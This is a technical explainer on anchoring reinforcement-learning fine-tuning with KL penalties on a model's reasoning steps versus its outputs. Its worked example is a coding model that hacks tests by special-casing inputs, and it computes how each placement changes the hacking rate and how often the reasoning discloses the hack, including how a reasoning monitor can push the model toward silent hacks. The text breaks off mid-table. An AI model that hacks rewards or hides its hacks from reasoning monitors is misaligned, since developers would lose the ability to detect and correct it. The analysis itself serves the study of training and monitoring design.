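# Regularizing a model's internal computation versus only its final outputs

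## Fine-tuning, reference models and the places an anchor can attach

Pretraining on a large body of text, images or recorded actions gives a model general abilities. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for a narrower task. When the task comes with a score instead of worked examples, developers use reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a program or a second network gives it a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Many recipes also subtract a penalty, called an anchor, that grows as the model departs from a frozen reference model. The reference model is usually a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

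Many models now produce their output in steps, such as pages of written reasoning or a series of progressively cleaner images. An anchor can apply to those steps or only to the final output.

### A coding model rewarded for passing tests

A language model that repairs software receives a bug report and a code repository, reads files, runs commands and submits a patch. It can be trained with a reward of 1 if the patch passes a test suite and 0 if it fails. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained coding models this way on tasks built from GitHub pull requests. Such tests check only the final state of the repository, so a passing patch earns the same reward whether the model worked it out or copied it from the internet.

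Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while failing at what its designers meant it to measure. For coding models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) counts an edit as a hack if its purpose is to pass the tests by means other than a correct general implementation. Examples include a branch that recognizes particular test inputs and returns the expected answers from a list, and code that disables the tests.

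In the Qwen Team's training data, about 60% of all attempts passed. The model retrieved an existing solution in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those passed. It overfit to the visible tests in 30% of attempts, and 51.62% of those passed. These associations are weak, but they indicate that the reward was more likely to strengthen retrieval than overfitting.

### KL divergence and anchor strength

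The usual anchor is a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two models give to samples drawn from the first. Write π for the model in training, π_ref for the reference model, x for the prompt and y for an output:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

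Suppose the coding model can either write a general fix or special-case the test inputs. The reference model writes the general fix 90% of the time and special-cases 10% of the time. After some training, the split is 50–50. The KL divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.368 nats, so KL divergence is not a true distance. Reinforcement learning usually uses the first direction. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, points out that this direction heavily penalizes any probability the new model puts where the reference model had little. If the reference model had special-cased only once in a thousand attempts, the divergence at 50–50 would have been 2.76 nats.

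Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the divergence. The multiplier β (beta) is the anchor strength, and it sets how much reward a given departure must earn. Suppose the test file contains an error, so that the general fix fails and only special-casing passes. Moving from 10% to 50% special-casing then gains 0.4 in expected reward and costs 0.511β, which is worthwhile only if β is below about 0.78. The best achievable policy has a closed form:

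$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here r is the reward. The optimum special-cases 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. The anchor penalizes departures from the reference model whether they are good or bad, so a better debugging method that the reference model used just as rarely would incur the same penalty as the hack.

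In practice, the training code samples an output from the current model and takes the difference between its log-probabilities under the current and reference models, instead of summing over every possible output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual setup, in which the reward arrives at the end of the output but the penalty is applied at each token (a word or piece of a word). Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the expected sum of these token-level divergences equals the divergence over the whole completion, provided that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the completion includes that reasoning, so a developer who uses the default penalty also anchors the reasoning steps, perhaps without intending to.

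### From melodies to human feedback

The idea came to neural sequence models from control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) pretrained a recurrent network on melodies and then rewarded it for obeying rules of music theory. Because the rules alone did not capture what makes a tune pleasant, they also measured the network's divergence from the probabilities given by a fixed copy of the pretrained network. They applied the same method to strings that encode drug-like molecules. The work on dialogue came later, although Lambert's chapter describes *Sequence Tutor* as being about dialogue agents. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a fixed batch of conversations that people had held with more than 40 earlier models. The rewards came from the human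 side of the chat, such as the sentiment of the replies and the length of the conversation. The chatbot could not try out new sentences during training, so the anchor kept it close to sentences that the data gave some evidence about.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the KL penalty to a large pretrained language model, GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning maximized the predicted score. The penalty encouraged variety and kept the text within the range where the reward model was reliable. In the style tasks it was also part of the task, since labelers judged style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the model trained for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". Runs with the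 same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments the team used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when it was below.

During that project, a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and overnight training pushed the model toward the kind of text labelers had rated worst. Its output was fluent and sexually explicit, whatever the prompt. The pressure toward natural language kept the text readable but did not prevent explicit content.

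*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same penalty for summarization, both to stop the model collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. The second reason makes the anchor a defence against reward hacking, but early evidence for that defence was less encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested it by training models against a weaker proxy reward model and measuring true quality with a "gold" one. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty did not improve quality at a given divergence. It made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would have. This result may be sensitive to training settings.

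Practice has since split. Lambert describes the KL penalty as still the most popular regularizer in learning from human feedback, but reports in *Lecture 10* that recipes for tool-using agents are dropping it. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the recent Kimi models train without a reference model. For TMax, a terminal agent that Lambert helped build, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. Lambert justifies dropping the penalty on the grounds that rewards from automatic checks are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. That may hold on average, but coding tests are automatic checks too, and the Qwen Team found that 28.57% of tasks across three benchmarks were resolved by hacking. After the team filtered out poor tasks and monitored the commands and edits behind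 each patch, that figure fell to 0.56% and honest solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

### Three ways of reaching an answer by steps

A model's intermediate computation is whatever it produces on the way to its output. In a reasoning language model, this is the chain of thought, the text the model writes before its answer. A coding model, for example, might note which function fails, guess at a cause, reject the guess and settle on a change. The model samples each token from an explicit probability distribution, which is easy to compare with the reference model's.

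A diffusion model, the common design for generating images, starts from random noise. At each step, the network estimates which part of the current image is noise, and the sampler removes some of it. A flow model works similarly, but its network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which every pixel value should change. The intermediate steps are the partly cleaned images. An anchor can compare the directions that the trained and reference networks give for the same noisy image.

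Other models compute in vectors that nobody reads. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, a language model that takes the last hidden state of the network (the vector from which it would normally choose a word) and feeds it straight back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big)_{\mathrm{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

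where E(x) is the embedded prompt, F is the network, g is either a learned map or no change at all, and h_t is the latent thought. After a set number of rounds the model goes back to writing ordinary tokens. A coding model built like this would go through several rounds of vectors before the first character of its patch, leaving no text for a reviewer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found no frontier model confirmed to reason this way. They do cite press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped design that allows more reasoning without text, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed.

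A latent plan is a hidden variable that a model chooses first and then acts on. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), one network maps a robot's current state and goal to a distribution over plans, and a second network chooses actions given the plan. *PlanDiv* (2026) gives a robot several plans for the same scene, decodes one candidate action sequence from each, and compares the candidates.

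### Where the anchor attaches

| Place | What the anchor compares | What the developer must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The two models' parameters | A squared difference between two lists of numbers; the reference model need not run |
| Hidden states | Vectors inside the two networks | A pass of both models over the same input, then a distance at chosen layers |
| Step distributions | The probabilities of each next step | Both models' distributions at every step, given the same earlier steps |
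| Output tokens | The probabilities of the answer's tokens, given the reasoning already written | The same log-ratios, at answer positions only |
| Output distribution | How often each answer appears, whatever steps led to it | Each answer's probability summed over all routes to it, or an estimate from many samples |

The output-distribution anchor in the last row is hard to compute because a coding model could reach the same patch through far too many reasoning texts to add up their probabilities. With only a few latent plans, the sum has only a few terms. This anchor is easy to confuse with the output-token anchor in the row above, which takes the reasoning as given instead of averaging over it.

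Models of similar design can be anchored in different places. *DeepLatent* (2026), which reasons about images partly in latent vectors, computes a KL divergence from the reference model at every latent position as well as at the text tokens. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) trains a language model that passes each token through the same layers several times. It spreads credit for the reward over all the loops but computes the KL divergence only on the token probabilities after the last one, so the earlier loops can change freely as long as those probabilities stay the same.

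### What a practitioner wants to know

Reward hacking is the first result to check. Drift is any change from the reference model that the task did not require, as when a model trained to fix Python bugs also starts answering history questions in a clipped, code-like style. Drift may be harmless. Capability retention refers more narrowly to whether the model can still do what it could before. Lambert recounts a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning on directions such as north and east cut per-step accuracy on left-and-right directions from 80.8% to 1.3%.

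The remaining result concerns the legibility of the steps, meaning whether a person can read and follow them. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade legibility from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow). Five reasoning models of that year scored between 97% and nearly 100% of the maximum on hard problems they had solved. Legible reasoning can still mislead if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the computation by which the model actually reached its answer. Davies and Bearman list several ways this can happen: the model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards, the text may merely accompany a computation that happens elsewhere in the network, or the wording may carry a hidden code. Legibility and faithfulness both affect monitorability, which is how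 well an observer who reads the reasoning can predict or detect the model's behaviour. Monitorability has declined since 2025, and OpenAI itself reported a substantial decrease for GPT-6 Astra.

For the coding model, there is a case for anchoring the reasoning steps to the reference model and a case for anchoring only the result. Learning to debug better usually means reasoning differently, and an anchor on the chain of thought penalizes every changed token. If only the patch is anchored, the reasoning can improve, but it can also become unreadable. Anchoring both does not guarantee that they are constrained equally. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers, with a KL penalty on every token. Changing a few answer tokens earns the reward with a smaller total penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning, so the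 optimization favours changing the answer. A developer who anchored the steps to keep them honest could end up with familiar-looking reasoning that does not support the answer.

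## What each placement holds fixed, with a small example

Whether an anchor on the reasoning keeps it honest depends on what the anchor leaves free to change, and for a small enough model one can work that out exactly. Let z stand for the steps and y for the output. In the coding model, z is the reasoning text and y is the patch. Suppose that only two things about an attempt matter: whether the reasoning mentions special-casing the tests, and whether the patch then does it. The reference model mentions the hack in 5% of attempts and goes on to hack in 90% of those. In all other attempts it hacks 1% of the time. These figures, and the results computed from them below, are illustrative arithmetic and not measurements. Out of 1,000 attempts by the reference model:

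| | Hack | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hack | 45 | 5 |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 9.5 | 940.5 |

The reference model therefore hacks in 5.45% of attempts. A hack is disclosed if the model mentions it in the reasoning that precedes it, and silent otherwise. The reference model discloses 83% of its hacks (45 of 54.5 per 1,000 attempts). The test file is faulty, as in the earlier example, so a hack earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt earns 0. The anchor strength β is 0.25.

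### Two ways to split one divergence

A full-path anchor is a penalty on the joint distribution of steps and output, p(z, y). The probability of a whole attempt is the probability of its reasoning times the probability of the patch given that reasoning, so the log-ratio between the trained and reference models is a sum of two log-ratios. Averaging over attempts by the trained model gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

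$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z,y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,y)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid z)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid z)\big)\Big]$$

The same joint probability also factors the other way round, as the probability of the patch times the probability of the reasoning given the patch. No model generates text in that order, but the identity holds anyway:

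$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z,y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,y)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid y)\big)\Big]$$

A full-path anchor penalizes the left-hand side. An output-distribution anchor penalizes only the divergence between p(y) and p_ref(y), and an output-token anchor penalizes only the average divergence between p(y | z) and p_ref(y | z). Since a KL divergence is never negative, the full-path penalty is at least as large as the output-distribution penalty. The two are equal only if the reasoning behind each patch has the same distribution as in the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bound for diffusion models. Developers of those models often penalize the divergence between whole denoising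 trajectories because nobody can directly compute the divergence between output distributions.

The gap between the two penalties measures how much the model has changed its route to a result without changing the result itself. Suppose a model produces hacks and honest patches in the same proportions as the reference model but no longer mentions hacks in its reasoning. Its output-distribution penalty is zero, while its full-path divergence is 0.10 nats. That extra penalty is useful to someone who cares about honest reasoning. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, count it as a defect. They want to preserve the variety of finished images, and the usual penalty restricts the sampling dynamics even when the images have not changed.

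p(y) is the probability of the patch averaged over all the reasoning the model might write, so it differs from the probability of the patch when the model skips the reasoning, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) makes clear. A developer who scores patches with the reasoning left blank would therefore anchor the second probability instead of p(y).

### The same hacking rate from two different anchors

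With a full-path anchor, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the joint divergence. Substituting the split that starts from the output gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)}_{\text{objective with an output-distribution anchor}} \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid y)\big)\Big]$$

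The reward depends only on the patch, so the choice of reasoning given the patch affects only the last term. That term is zero when p(z | y) matches the reference model, and any other choice lowers the objective. The remaining terms are the objective of the output-distribution anchor, so both anchors have the same best output distribution, p*(y) = p_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. This is the exponential formula from the previous section, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

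*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. For any output distribution q, the objective equals β(log Z − KL(q ‖ p*)), which is largest when q equals p*.

When the reward is 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). In the example, the odds of a hack start at 5.45 to 94.55, or 0.058. Multiplying by e⁴ ≈ 54.6 gives odds of 3.15, which is a hacking rate of 76%.

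The two anchors affect the reasoning differently. Under the full-path anchor, the reasoning behind each kind of patch keeps its reference proportions, so the model still discloses 83% of its hacks. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two samples with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. A disclosed hack and a silent hack are two such samples, so their ratio stays at 45 to 9.5 for any β. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for diffusion models, that under exact optimization the path leading to a given final sample keeps its pretrained distribution.

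This doesn't mean that the model goes on reasoning as it did before. It now mentions the hack in 63% of attempts, up from 5%. The increase follows from how much reward each kind of reasoning leads to. Brown and colleagues define a value for any partly written completion, which for finished reasoning comes to

$$V(z) = \beta \log \sum_y p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid z)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the example, V is 0.974 for reasoning that mentions the hack and 0.107 for reasoning that does not. At the full-path optimum, the probability of each reasoning text is its reference probability times e^(V(z)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Uehara and colleagues derive the same rule for the partly cleaned images at every noise level.

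The divergence at this optimum is 1.67 nats. If we split it in the order the model writes, 1.24 nats come from the changed reasoning and 0.43 from the changed patches given the reasoning. If we split it the other way, all 1.67 nats come from the output distribution, so the full-path anchor preserves the distribution of reasoning given the patch. A reviewer who sees a hacked patch can therefore expect the reasoning to have mentioned the hack as often as before. However, silent hacks still rise with the total number of hacks, from 9.5 to 132 per 1,000 attempts.

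An output-distribution anchor also gives 76% hacking, but the objective has the same value whatever share of its hacks the model discloses. Other features of training, such as the order in which the model learns things, then determine that share.

In a method that Anil and colleagues analyse, one anchor can easily turn into the other. The developer samples outputs from the reference model, keeps each one with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and trains on the kept samples. These follow p*(y), and the developer never has to compute a divergence. In the example, this keeps every hack and 1.8% of the honest attempts. It discards 93% of all samples, and 76% of those kept are hacks. If the developer trains on whole attempts, 83% of the hacks in the data come with reasoning that discloses them, and exact training would reproduce the full-path optimum. If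 the developer strips out the reasoning and trains only on the patches, the data contain no information about disclosure.

### The output-token anchor leaves the reasoning free

Under an output-token anchor, for each reasoning text z, the optimal model raises the odds of a hack above their reference value given z. Its reward minus penalty is then V(z), the same quantity as above. The objective doesn't penalize changes to the reasoning itself, so the optimum puts all its probability on the reasoning with the highest V.

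In the example, the trained model always writes reasoning that mentions the hack and then hacks 99.8% of the time, so every hack is disclosed. The reference model already hacked 90% of the time after such reasoning, so the divergence the anchor penalizes is only 0.095 nats. The overall output distribution, however, has moved by 2.89 nats. An output-token anchor therefore puts no upper limit on how far the outputs drift, even though it applies only to output tokens.

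Disclosure is complete because the anchor ties the patch to the reasoning. The reference model almost never hacks after reasoning that does not mention a hack, so a silent hack incurs a large penalty. The model can avoid most of that penalty by writing the reasoning that would have led the reference model to hack. In an experiment published in June 2026 by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, moving the penalty from all tokens to only the output tokens roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning.

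However, this result depends on the example having only two kinds of reasoning. Suppose there is also a garbled string that the reference model writes once in a billion attempts, and after which it hacks 95% of the time. The string's V is slightly higher than that of readable reasoning that mentions the hack, so the optimal policy under the output-token anchor always writes the string. Under a full-path anchor, always writing it would incur a penalty of 20.7 nats, or 5.2 units of reward at β = 0.25, for a hack worth 1. The output-token anchor favours reasoning that the reference model would act on, whether or not people can read it.

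### When the reference model rarely mentions hacks

The 83% disclosure rate came from the reference model, so a different reference model gives a different rate. Suppose the reward and β stay the same, but the reference model mentions the hack in only 0.1% of attempts. It hacks in half of those attempts and in 0.2% of the rest. Overall, it hacks in 0.25% of attempts and discloses 20% of those hacks.

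| | Hacks, 5% reference | Disclosed, 5% reference | Hacks, 0.1% reference | Disclosed, 0.1% reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 83% | 0.25% | 20% |
| Full-path anchor | 76% | 83% | 12% | 20% |
| Output-distribution anchor | 76% | undetermined | 12% | undetermined |
| Output-token anchor | 99.8% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

*The percentages in the column headings are how often the reference model mentions the hack. "Disclosed" is the share of hacks that the reasoning mentions.*

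With the 0.1% reference, the full-path anchor prevents most of the hacking, but the model doesn't mention four in five of the remaining hacks. Lowering β would produce more hacks, with the same proportion unmentioned. Always mentioning the hack would add a penalty of 6.9 nats, or 1.7 units of reward, which is more than the reward from a hack. An output-token anchor does not penalize that change, and the hacking rate rises from 0.25% to 98%.

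The better placement depends on whether a monitor blocks disclosed hacks. If a monitor reads the reasoning and blocks every attempt that mentions a hack, silent hacks still get through in 13% of attempts under the full-path anchor with the 5% reference and 9.6% with the 0.1% reference. None get through under the output-token anchor. If nobody reads the reasoning, the full-path anchor is better with either reference.

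An anchor on every token pushes the change into the answer, as *Don't Peek at the Answer* argues, when the reference model seldom writes reasoning that leads to the reward, or when better reasoning would have to differ from the reference's at many tokens. The two reference models illustrate the first condition. With the 5% reference, most of the divergence is in the reasoning, but with the 0.1% reference, only 0.06 nats are in the reasoning and 0.30 are in the patch given the reasoning, as *Don't Peek at the Answer* would predict. The second condition depends on how the penalty adds up across tokens. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related calculation for models that alternate between writing text and deciding whether to stop, in which the penalty on the text has one term per token and the penalty on the decision has a single term. But a term is zero wherever the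 trained model and the reference agree. If the trained model differs only in how often it raises the idea of a hack, and then continues as the reference would have, the penalty is the same for ten tokens of reasoning as for ten thousand.

### Where real training departs from the formulas

All of these results assume that training finds the exact optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that when it does not, the objective falls short of its best value by β times the divergence between the trained model and the optimum. For the full-path anchor with the 5% reference, keeping the hacking rate at 76% but making every hack silent lowers the objective by 0.33, a third of the reward for a hack. With the 0.1% reference, the same change lowers it by only 0.007. A shortfall that small could easily be lost in training noise, so the guarantee that reasoning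 keeps its reference proportions is weakest where disclosure was already rare.

In diffusion models, training usually leaves the distribution of the starting noise fixed. This biases the full-path optimum unless training also adjusts that distribution, as Uehara and colleagues propose.

Limited capacity can do more damage, because a network may be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as valid if the first and last symbols match. The reference model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it cannot carry the first symbol forward to the last position. This prevents it from matching the optimum, which makes valid sequences more likely while keeping their relative frequencies. But it can write the same valid sequence every time. Among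 the policies this model can represent, the one that best covers the reference model's valid sequences (measured by KL divergence in the opposite direction) produces a valid sequence only about 39% of the time. As β shrinks, differences in reward outweigh differences in divergence, and repeating one valid sequence eventually scores better on the objective. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about large models. A coding model that collapsed onto one memorized attempt would disclose either all of its hacks or none, whatever the reference model did.

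The most practical exception is a reward that depends on the steps. Suppose a monitor subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a hack. With the 5% reference, the three anchors respond very differently:

- Under the full-path anchor, hacking falls from 76% to 47%, and the share of hacks disclosed falls from 83% to 39%.
- Under the output-distribution anchor, the model hacks as often as before and discloses nothing. A deduction of 0.001 would have had the same effect, because changing the reasoning costs nothing.
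- Under the output-token anchor, the model goes on disclosing every hack until the deduction exceeds 0.87, the difference in V between the two kinds of reasoning. Beyond that point it stops mentioning hacks and hacks silently in 36% of attempts.

A bonus for shorter reasoning would have the same effect if mentioning the hack took extra words. An output-distribution anchor is therefore a poor choice for anyone who relies on the reasoning being informative, unless something else in the training keeps it informative.

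### Equal β is not equal constraint

At β = 0.25, the full-path anchor allows much less hacking than the output-token anchor, but this comparison mixes the effect of placement with the effect of strength. With a weaker full-path anchor, hacking would be as high as with the output-token anchor, reaching 99.8% with the 5% reference at β = 0.11 and 98% with the 0.1% reference at β = 0.10. The two placements would then earn the same reward and differ only in disclosure. Under the full-path anchor, 83% of hacks would be disclosed with the 5% reference and 20% with the 0.1% reference, compared with 100% under the output-token anchor.

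A match in the other direction may be impossible. Raising β makes the output-token anchor hold the patch closer to what the reference model would write after the same reasoning, but the model can still choose the reasoning. However large β is, the optimum under this anchor hacks at least 90% of the time with the 5% reference and at least 50% of the time with the 0.1% reference. Strengthening the anchor therefore eventually stops reducing hacking, and anyone who wanted to reduce it further would have to stop training early or move the anchor.

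Even for a single placement, β means different things with different reference models. Dymetman works out the value needed for 90% of outputs to pass a check. It is 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time, while a reference model that already passes 90% of the time needs no push from the reward at all. Dymetman recommends specifying the target success rate instead and converting it to β:

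$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-A}{A}$$

Here μ is the target success rate and A is the reference model's success rate, which the developer can estimate from a batch of samples. With the 0.1% reference, β would have to be 0.14 instead of 0.25 for the full-path anchor to give 76% hacking.

Task reward is the natural quantity on which to match the models, because it is the only one that every run is trained to raise. Matching on it also prevents an anchor from looking better merely because it slows training, which would reduce hacking after a fixed number of steps. Early work on reward-model over-optimization found a similar effect, with a KL penalty behaving like early stopping. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) defends ranking training methods by reward minus penalty, since this reflects how close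 each one comes to the optimum. But that argument requires the methods to share an objective, and anchors in different places subtract different penalties. Matching on divergence would require choosing whether to measure it over the path, the outputs or the output tokens, and each choice favours a different anchor.

In the example, models that earn equal reward hack equally often, because only hacks earn anything. In a real coding environment, an honest fix usually earns the same reward as a hack, so two models with the same pass rate can hack at quite different rates. Detecting that difference requires a second measurement that the training reward did not include. The anchor that leaves fewer hacks at the same pass rate is the better defence.

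Passaro and colleagues used matched comparison on an image model. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, took the first checkpoint from each seed that reached a chosen reward, and then measured variety and drift. A configuration counted as reaching the threshold only if all three seeds did. They also varied β, the strength of the ordinary anchor, so that a new method had to beat the baseline at its best strength. On a task that tests whether the image contains the right objects in the right arrangement, the baseline reached a score of 0.96 with β = 2, but with β = 4 it fell short of 0.95 and dropped out of the comparison. On a task that tests whether the model can draw legible text, the scores did not consistently rise or fall with β. The baseline reached 0.96 at strengths of 2, 4 and 5 but only 0.95 at 3 and 6.

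## Anchoring a language model's reasoning tokens

The optima in the previous section assume that training follows the exact divergence between the two models. With a language model, the developer has to estimate that divergence from sampled text. Some ways of using the estimate in code can produce a different anchor from the one the developer intended.

### From a sampled response to a penalty

The training code samples a response from the current model, then runs the reference model over the same text to score each token. This second pass adds fairly little time because the reference model doesn't generate anything. *Don't Peek at the Answer* reports timings for a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the second pass took 3.0 of the 37.7 seconds in each training step and generating the responses took 20.1.

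Next, the code turns each pair of probabilities into a penalty. Let ρ be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the current model's. The three common estimators, which the researcher John Schulman popularized, are

$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

The coding model special-cases the tests 50% of the time, while its reference did so 10% of the time. If we treat that choice as a single token, the true KL divergence is 0.511 nats.

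| Sampled choice | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fix (ρ = 1.8) | −0.588 | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| Special-casing (ρ = 0.2) | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |

On average, k1 and k3 are correct, while k2 is accurate only when the two models are close. The k3 estimator is appealing because it is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. Its standard deviation here is 0.30, against 1.10 for k1. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise differently, by computing the divergence at each position over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. In this example, that would give 0.511 every time.

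The last step is to put the penalty into the training objective, through either the reward or the loss. Subtracting it from the reward as a plain number leads reinforcement learning to make heavily penalized tokens less probable. Adding it to the loss means differentiating it along with the other terms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for learning from human feedback, subtracts the penalty from the reward. According to *SeRL* (2025), so do two simpler algorithms, RLOO and Reinforce++, which use k1. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average, adds k3 to the loss.

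### When the gradient belongs to a different penalty

The KL divergence is an average over the model's own samples. Changing the weights changes the log-ratio of each sample, but it also changes how often each sample occurs. Differentiating the estimate accounts only for the first effect, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out. Suppose that a single weight sets the log-odds of special-casing. The gradient of the true divergence is 0.549, which pulls the model back toward its reference. The average gradients from the estimators are:

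| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.549 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.281 | 0.549 |
| k3 | 0.149 | 0.400 |

Putting k1 in the loss provides no anchoring and only adds noise to the gradient. Putting k2 in the loss gives the right gradient, even though k2 estimates the divergence incorrectly. With k3, the 0.400 is the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. Tang and Munos call this regularization incidental, since it comes entirely from the terms added to k1 to reduce its variance.

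With k3 in the reward, the penalty can push in the wrong direction. Suppose training has left special-casing at 1% of attempts, compared with 10% in the reference model. Each special-cased attempt then has a k3 of 6.70, and subtracting that from its reward makes special-casing even rarer. Penalizing the true KL divergence would push the rate back toward 10%.

The swapped divergence matters for reward hacking because it averages over the reference model's samples. It therefore mainly measures how much probability the reference's usual behaviour has lost, so a rare behaviour can become more common with little added penalty. The faulty test file from the previous section gives an example, with β = 0.25 and a whole attempt treated as a single draw. With the reference model that mentions hacks 5% of the time, the best policy hacks in 77% of attempts under the swapped divergence and 76% under the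 usual one. With the reference that mentions them 0.1% of the time, the figures are 75% and 12%.

Each token in a response affects which tokens follow, and therefore their penalties, but code that differentiates each token's penalty separately ignores this effect. For example, a model might still mention the hack in 5% of attempts, as its reference does, and behave like the reference after doing so. When its reasoning doesn't mention the hack, however, it now hacks half the time. Its patches then diverge from the reference's by 1.61 nats without a mention and by zero with one, so mentioning the hack more often would lower the divergence of the whole attempt. But the penalty on the reasoning itself is already at its minimum of zero, so the token-by-token gradient doesn't encourage this.

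The correct gradient weights each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. Putting k1 in the reward produces this weighting if the algorithm credits each token with the penalties that follow it. GRPO's version doesn't correspond to any standard divergence between whole responses. It isn't the swapped divergence, because that requires samples from the reference model and GRPO samples from the model in training. The exact optima in the previous section therefore describe k1 in the reward much better than they describe GRPO.

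*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every β from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, several runs were unstable. Training was stable with k3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Both configurations used the same β, and lowering β improved scores in both, so some of the advantage may come from k1 in the reward constraining the model less at a given β.

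### Choosing which tokens to penalize

A developer can multiply each token's penalty by a weight. A weight of zero on the reasoning, for example, produces an output-token anchor.

| Tokens covered | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
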